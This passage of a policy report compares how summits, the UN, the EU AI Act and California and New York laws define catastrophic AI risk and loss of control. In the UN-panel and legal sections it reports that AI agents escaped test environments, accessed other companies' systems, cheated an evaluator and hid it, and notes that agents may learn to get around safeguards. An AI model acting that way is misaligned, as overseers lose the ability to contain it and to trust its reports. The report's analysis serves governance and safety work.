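Not everyone who took part signed, although Macron wrote afterwards that "all" participants had made commitments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was among the roughly 50 people who joined the discussions, Stanciuc reports, but the United States did not sign. China did not sign either. Of the 20 countries that launched the September call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed by 10 November. Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission had not.

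Some of those missing from the list may have hesitated because of the stronger wording, but others may not have been at the meeting or may have needed more time to approve the text. The list was one day old and still open.

Google and Meta were the most prominent companies missing, along with xAI, Amazon and every Chinese developer. All four American firms had signed the Seoul commitments, as had Zhipu, so they cannot have opposed voluntary commitments on principle. Their absence means that a shared framework for evaluating frontier models leaves out several of the developers whose models it would most need to cover.

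| Text | Terms used for the danger | Signatories | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared risks, study them and develop national policies |
| Seoul texts, May 2024 | "Severe" risks; models that "evade human oversight" | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies at first | Governments: work on risk thresholds. Companies: publish their own thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them |
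| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Risks to reliable information | About 60 governments and bodies, including China but not the United States or Britain | Cooperate on access, energy and work |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No catastrophic risk or loss of control | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Support voluntary projects |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security"; AI must stay under human control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, about 30 countries by November; the United States and China absent at launch | Requests to companies, governments and UN members, but no pledges |
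| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Model misalignment", "loss of control", "systemic risks" | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November, without the United States, China, Google or Meta | Common evaluation framework, published results, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels |

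## Scientific reports and United Nations texts

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts take seriously the possibility that AI could lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". They could include this statement because governments did not have to approve the text. Governments have left the word "extinction" out of their main joint declarations on AI.

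### How governments commission expert opinion

Leaders at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and an interim version came out the following May. Bengio wrote in the report that more than 70 experts had contributed, including 32 nominated by countries. It made no policy recommendations, "as requested". The first full edition followed in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and the second edition in February 2026.

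Governments influence such a report mostly before writing begins. They chose the subject, ruled out recommendations and nominated advisers. For the 2026 edition, the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept. By contrast, government delegates to the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each report line by line, so a delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes.

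The published list of countries and organisations with advisers on the 2026 edition includes China, India and the EU, but not the United States. However, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the Expert Survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks p(doom) estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

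The team also narrowed the subject for 2026 to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel. This narrower scope may make the second edition seem more focused on extreme dangers.

### One passage in two editions

The section on loss of control shows what changed in a year:

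| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
| What experts think | Some find it implausible, some think it has a modest likelihood but would be severe, and some think it likely | Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |
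| What it would take | Greater capabilities, and AI systems using them to undermine control | The same, plus a deployment environment that gives the systems an opportunity |
| Worst outcome | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | The same |

The newer definition covers a case that the older one arguably doesn't. If people could stop a rogue system only by switching off a continent's data centres for a month, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would be enormously disruptive. The 2026 edition contains both definitions, because its executive summary still uses the older phrase.

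The change in how the reports describe expert opinion matters more. The 2025 report said that some experts thought loss of control likely. The 2026 report groups those experts with others who think it likely enough to merit attention, which could mean a probability of 1% or 90%. The February 2026 poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security shows that some people still held the more alarmed view.

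Neither edition gives the number of experts in each camp. Both attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Leaving out numbers avoids the problems of the surveys, but a minister who reads that "experts disagree" can't tell whether the sceptics are a handful or a majority.

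The 2026 section also leaves out "passive loss of control", in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they no longer govern themselves. The handover that AI executives argued about in autumn 2026 would therefore not count as loss of control as the section uses the term.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty of deciding when to act on AI risks. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

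Suppose, as an invented example, that safety rules would cost $1 billion and completely prevent a $100 billion disaster. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would settle whether it is. Adopting the rules now costs $1 billion either way. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government either adopts the rules a year later for $1 billion or suffers the disaster first. Waiting is cheaper on average only if a real danger would have less than about a 9% chance of causing the disaster within that year.

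Much therefore depends on how quickly the danger could arrive, which is one of the points experts disagree about most. The example also overstates what research can achieve, since a year of study rarely settles anything. And it leaves out the possibility that the rules are badly designed, which is the main worry about acting early.

Some measures largely avoid the dilemma. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, places little burden on companies and produces evidence that policymakers lack. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to withhold important information, so governments could correct part of the shortage of evidence.

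The report shows how quickly evidence becomes outdated. It drew on research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems could not yet work alone long enough to cause loss of control. In May 2026, three months after the report's publication, AI agents at OpenAI began breaking out of their test environments. People stopped those agents, so the incident does not refute the report's conclusion but makes it much less reassuring.

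### The UN's own panel

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines.

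Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, and they may inform policy but not prescribe it. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel describes the content as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Seeking such a consensus gives members some of the same reasons as diplomats to soften a disputed sentence.

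Bengio described such a dispute while the panel was at work. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for an association of former General Assembly presidents, quotes him as writing that most members were much more worried about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not to name loss of control as a plausible consequence. He wrote that the resistance came from members with ties to industry but "also from ordinary academics".

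The slides for the former presidents also use evidence less carefully in one place, stating that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from an inability to control AI. This figure appears to come from the Expert Survey's question about control, but that question also covered permanent disempowerment, and the slides credit another organisation.

Bengio's prediction proved about half right when the preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. In the executive summary, the members write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without defining a catastrophe. They add that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but don't describe what might happen as a result. Before this passage, they discuss harms that are already happening, such as AI-generated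 images of child sexual abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs.

The panel also adopted the evidence dilemma, but warned more strongly about acting too late than about acting too early. Its members wrote that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decisions that depend on it.

The best-known sentence from the launch comes from a press release and does not appear in the executive summary. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying in the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by UNRIC, a UN information office, attributes the warning to the whole panel and changes it to say that AI "could" cause such harm. Bengio's statement was about the limits of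 present knowledge and is easier to defend than a prediction.

### What the panel said was "unravelling"

On 21 September 2026, the day national leaders called for human control of frontier AI, the panel published its first brief on a single subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's page for the brief summarises what happened at OpenAI between May and July. Agents in cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had set up the tests but did not direct the agents' individual steps.

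The panel offers two explanations in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that today's training can produce agents with their own goals, which deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Such agents might also learn how a safeguard works and get around it. The panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

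That sentence concerns a general approach to safety. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, instead describes "current firewalls" as unravelling, which sounds like a fault in a particular piece of security software.

The brief has a lower threshold for loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. The panel's definition covers any autonomous AI system that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop", whether or not regaining control would be costly or impossible, so a system that people struggled to stop for a week could qualify. The panel can therefore treat the summer's events as closely related to loss of control without contradicting the February report. The panel does not predict a severe case or estimate its probability, and it warns against treating this uncertainty as evidence of safety.

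Bengio said in the press release that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the three conditions in the 2026 edition of his other report, where they were still hypothetical.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. They argue that this turns a company's misconduct into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and sidelines legal liability, a long-established remedy. They also question why the panel chose this incident first and criticise the panel as opaque.

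Their point about responsibility is good, because OpenAI controlled the environment and the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without the third condition. But the two explanations are compatible. A company can be negligent in containing a system that has also learned to cheat, and stricter liability would not by itself show anyone how to train a system that doesn't cheat. The panel also went beyond technical fixes, reviewing incident reporting and independent scrutiny in fields such as aviation. Its mandate prevents it from recommending new liability rules.

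The panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to say which way such ties would sway the members. The brief embarrassed OpenAI, but Tucker and colleagues read it as also drawing attention away from the company's liability.

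### From the General Assembly to the Security Council

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, from an American draft and without a vote. The resolution is mainly about using AI for sustainable development. Member states resolved to narrow the digital divide and protect human rights, and described badly designed or malicious AI largely as an obstacle to development. They did not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. The Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity that July, also without a vote.

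Governments promised the scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The Compact does not mention catastrophic risk from AI. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, in which the same governments say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but do not link those risks to AI.

In July 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked AI companies to run on renewable energy by 2030. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), he said the defining question was whether AI would "reduce inequalities or reinforce them". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026) reports that in mid-September he called for coordinated international action on AI's risks. According to the Finnish announcement, he also regards uncontrolled AI as an existential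 risk.

Speakers at the Security Council have been blunter about AI risk than General Assembly resolutions. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng warned of a risk of human extinction. The council deals with threats to peace, and its guests speak for themselves without having to negotiate their wording. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the contrast in September 2025, when the Security Council debated military AI while delegates at a General Assembly meeting discussed economic growth, medicine, misinformation and human rights.

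The Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 included both sides of the summer's breach. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists the planned speakers in order as Bengio, Altman and then, remotely, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The developers asked for international safety standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* gives their reasons as the risks of AI escaping human control, biological weapons and the concentration of power among too few people.

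Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio told the council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Two days earlier, the panel he co-chairs had offered options without recommending any. He was free to go further as an individual, but listeners could easily have mistaken his proposal for the panel's.

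The Security Council can bind member states, which the General Assembly generally cannot. But the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier AI, can each veto Council resolutions, so a binding limit on the technology would pass only if neither voted against it.

| Text or meeting | Words for extreme danger from AI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | None | Development, human rights and access |
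| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | None | Digital access, rights and cooperation |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | "Catastrophic outcomes" | Benefits, present harms, unequal access and future risks |
| UN panel's brief, September 2026 | "Loss of control" | Misaligned AI agents |
| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | "Catastrophic risks" (Bengio); escape from human control (company heads) | International security |

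### Why many states prefer to discuss access

For many governments, the most obvious problem with AI is that their citizens have too little access to it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A government with no AI developers on its territory can't slow the development of the most advanced AI, but it can ask for computers, training and data in its own languages. Developing countries also hold most of the votes in the General Assembly.

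Some may suspect that safety rules would preserve the advantage of those already ahead in AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, since it recognised five nuclear powers and required all its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Limits on training powerful models could have a similar result if they took effect after American and Chinese companies had built theirs.

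The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has forewords by two ministers with different priorities. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, praised international research and his country's AI Security Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

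Poorer countries have reason to care about loss of control over AI, because a failure at an American company could affect their hospitals and banks. The UN panel warns that AI failures can cross borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It also finds that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Paying to train evaluators in those countries would improve their access to the technology and let them check the companies' safety claims themselves.

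## How laws in Europe and US states define the risk

Since 2024, the EU, California and New York have written legal definitions of large-scale risk from AI. Diplomats can endorse a declaration without agreeing on what counts as a catastrophe, but a law that penalises companies has to be more precise, so that companies can tell whether it applies to them and judges can tell whether a company has broken it. None of the definitions mentions extinction. California and New York set minimums for the number of victims and the damage in dollars, while the EU describes kinds of harm and sets no minimum.

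### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model.

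This definition can cover harms that kill nobody, such as a popular model misleading millions of voters. It might not cover an attack that killed 60 people if the attacker could have done the same with much weaker software, because the risk would not be specific to the most capable models.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions loss of control. It lists several dangers that "international approaches" had identified as deserving attention, including weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase also appears, word for word, in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had issued about five weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. Diplomatic wording thus entered the law very quickly, though only in a non-binding recital. The same recital mentions an event that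 sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", a far smaller harm than human extinction.

Regulators cannot measure systemic risk directly, so the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. If one chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in about 12 days. The American states set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, which would take the same chips almost four months.

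The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The Act therefore lets a developer above the limit argue that its model is an exception, and it lets the European Commission designate a model below the limit. The Commission can consider, for instance, the size of the training data or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Experts advising California's governor pointed to this flexibility as an example, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

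The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves the details to a code of practice.

### Four risks in the code of practice

The Commission published the code in July 2025. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

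- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes such attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more harmful.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: people use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

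Companies must therefore assess loss of control as a separate risk, whether or not it would cause deaths. Signatories to the code decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept, though the Commission can object to their limits. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but the code also gives the Commission a way to check what they do.

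Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Other critics thought the code was too narrow. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained in March 2025 that a draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to democracy and fundamental rights. The four risks include harmful manipulation, which covers part of that concern, but not large-scale discrimination.

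### What the EU can enforce

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

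In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal left the definition of systemic risk and the presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> operations unchanged.

The Act may not cover events like those of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of training and test environments, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies to the incident, and the Commission could answer that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. Bloomberg says the Commission is planning investigations, which may settle the question.

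### "Critical harm" in California's vetoed bill

California's legislators first tried to regulate these risks in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. An early version let developers declare a model safe only if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that it had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since a better test might reveal it later.

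By August legislators had replaced this idea with "critical harm", which describes the damage itself. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a critical harm is any of the following that a covered model causes or materially enables:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
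- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did the same
- other grave harms of comparable severity

Legislators did not say how many casualties count as "mass" casualties, and the last item leaves much for judges to decide. A developer could not have known the exact threshold, but it would have had trouble arguing that 60 deaths fell below it.

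Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. Because the bill mainly covered models that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for most of them.

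Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Opponents argued that it would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from publishing models that anyone can modify. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis with a warning letter by current and former OpenAI employees. The staff described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which helps explain why critics called the bill premature.

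Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he asked for rules based on empirical evidence.

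Newsom did not criticise the definition of critical harm. His point about small models is sound, but it supports covering more models, which would have made the bill more burdensome. A year later he signed a law with the same computing-power threshold and an added revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California's law

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to lead a study of how to regulate frontier AI, and they reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. They also recommended making companies disclose what they know. Tobacco firms hid their own evidence that smoking causes cancer, and AI companies also know more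 about their products than anyone else does.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition in full. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

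- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, as well as falls in the value of company shares. Because all the harm must come from one incident, a hundred separate AI-run frauds that cost $20 million each would not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion together. Legislators set no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a company that sees a one in 10,000 chance of disaster has to decide for itself whether that risk is material.

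Loss of control is less central here than in the EU's code. A model's escape from its developer is on the list, but an escape that harmed nobody would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to enough deaths, injuries or damage.

In July 2025, while the bill was in the legislature, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still put the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators later lowered it to 50, which broadened the definition, but most of the other late changes weakened the bill. They dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

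The statement on extinction had some background influence on the bill. In their September analysis, committee staff wrote that loss of control was one of the concerns that led hundreds of experts to sign it. The legislature was milder in its own findings, writing only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The definition that companies must apply sets the threshold at harm to more than 50 people.

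### What a Californian company has to do

Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The EU's Act may not cover internal use, even though a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it.

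The law does not forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that releases one still complies if it reports honestly and follows its published plan, provided the plan allows the release. The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to report them.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It is debatable whether the OpenAI agents' escape in 2026 was such an incident. Most categories of incident require death, injury or the harm that defines a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents tried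 to hide their cheating, and a hacking test is not designed to provoke that. The answer would depend largely on whether breaking into another company's systems shows an increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would turn safety practices that several leading companies already followed into legal duties, so that competition would not tempt them to do less. The company preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups also supported SB 53. The law is easy to defend because companies already did most of what it requires, but for the same reason it will probably not change their behaviour much unless they are tempted to backslide.

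The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a risky model, so lawmakers should consider the model and ignore the developer's size. The governor's experts had given the same warning. The associations also called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, although it equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

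### New York's three versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. As in SB 1047, developers could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

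Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that companies had not kept their voluntary promises. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes him as saying the bill held them to "even less than what they promised". Critics warned that the bill could slow innovation and leave the country with conflicting rules, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back some of what she wanted to remove. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace most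 of it with language close to California's. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order intended to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, lowering the threshold from 100 people to more than 50, and drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It also copies California's finding that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks but omits the examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, though the definition itself includes evasion of control.

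New York went beyond California in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can issue rules. Large developers must register to operate a frontier model in the state, but the registration covers their ownership and contact details and does not require them to show that the model is safe. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

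Some of the duties that California and New York removed may return. Hochul said New York could also require a "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. California's SB 1047 would have required one. A New York State Senate bill, *An act to amend the general business law*, would have New York's new AI oversight office set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that is modelled on those of California and New York, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It also requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

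| Law or bill | Models or companies covered | Limit on releasing a model | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Mainly above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | None may pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of training costs, then 30% |
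| SB 53 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | None | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed | Mainly above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | None may pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | Large developers must register | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

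### One attack under each definition

Suppose an attack involving a frontier model kills 60 people, seriously injures nobody else and causes $300 million in damage. The definitions concern risks, so a developer has to assess beforehand whether its model could foreseeably contribute to such an attack, and the answer depends on how the attackers use the model.

In one version, a terrorist group makes a nerve agent with the model's expert guidance. In another, hackers use the model to write the software for an attack on a power grid, but direct every step themselves. In a third, an AI agent shuts down the grid with nobody supervising it.

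| Definition | Nerve agent | Hackers using AI | AI agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| SB 1047 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The answers under the EU AI Act are uncertain because it requires a significant impact on the EU market and a danger specific to the most capable models. Under SB 1047, the $300 million in damage would have fallen below the threshold, so the answer would have depended on whether a court accepted 60 deaths as mass casualties.

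New York's original definition excludes all three attacks, because 60 deaths and $300 million in damage fall below its thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in damage. But a real nerve agent attack that killed 60 people would probably also seriously injure at least 40 others, which would have met the first threshold.

The ways of causing harm that a law lists can matter more than the number of victims. California's law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack directed by people falls outside the definition even if it kills 60,000. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack, because it was enough for the model to give precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The gap is serious because AI companies' security reports show that criminals already use AI in this way. California's legislators named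 AI-enabled hacking in their findings, but the definition they adopted covers only part of it.

### From 50 people to everyone

| Source of the threshold | People harmed | Multiple of California's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 1 |
| RAISE Act as passed | 100 killed or seriously injured | 2 |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | 20,000 |
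| Forecasting tournament | More than 10% of humanity killed, about 800 million people | 16 million |
| Extinction | About 8 billion killed | 160 million |

Laws and surveys use the word "catastrophic" for harms that differ by a factor of about ten million in the number of people affected. Extinction would affect about ten times as many people as the largest of these harms, and about 160 million times as many as California's threshold of 50. The financial thresholds are much closer together. SB 1047 used $500 million and the Delphi study $100 billion, a factor of 200.

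A low threshold has practical advantages. Developers can test for smaller dangers, and doing so may reveal larger ones, because many of the abilities that could kill 50 people could also kill far more. Each threshold is only a minimum, so foreseeable human extinction would count as a catastrophic risk in California if it happened in one of the ways the law lists.

Because the threshold is low, these laws also don't prove that legislators fear extinction. A legislator who finds the idea of extinction from AI absurd could vote for SB 53 because of chemical weapons alone. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, however great the danger. A company would face the same maximum for hiding evidence that its model might kill everyone as for hiding evidence that it might kill 51 people.

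## US federal documents since 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California and New York later used in their laws. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In July 2026 Congress was still discussing drafts of a federal law on testing frontier models, so federal policy on extreme risks from AI has consisted mostly of presidential orders.

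### Biden's order of October 2023

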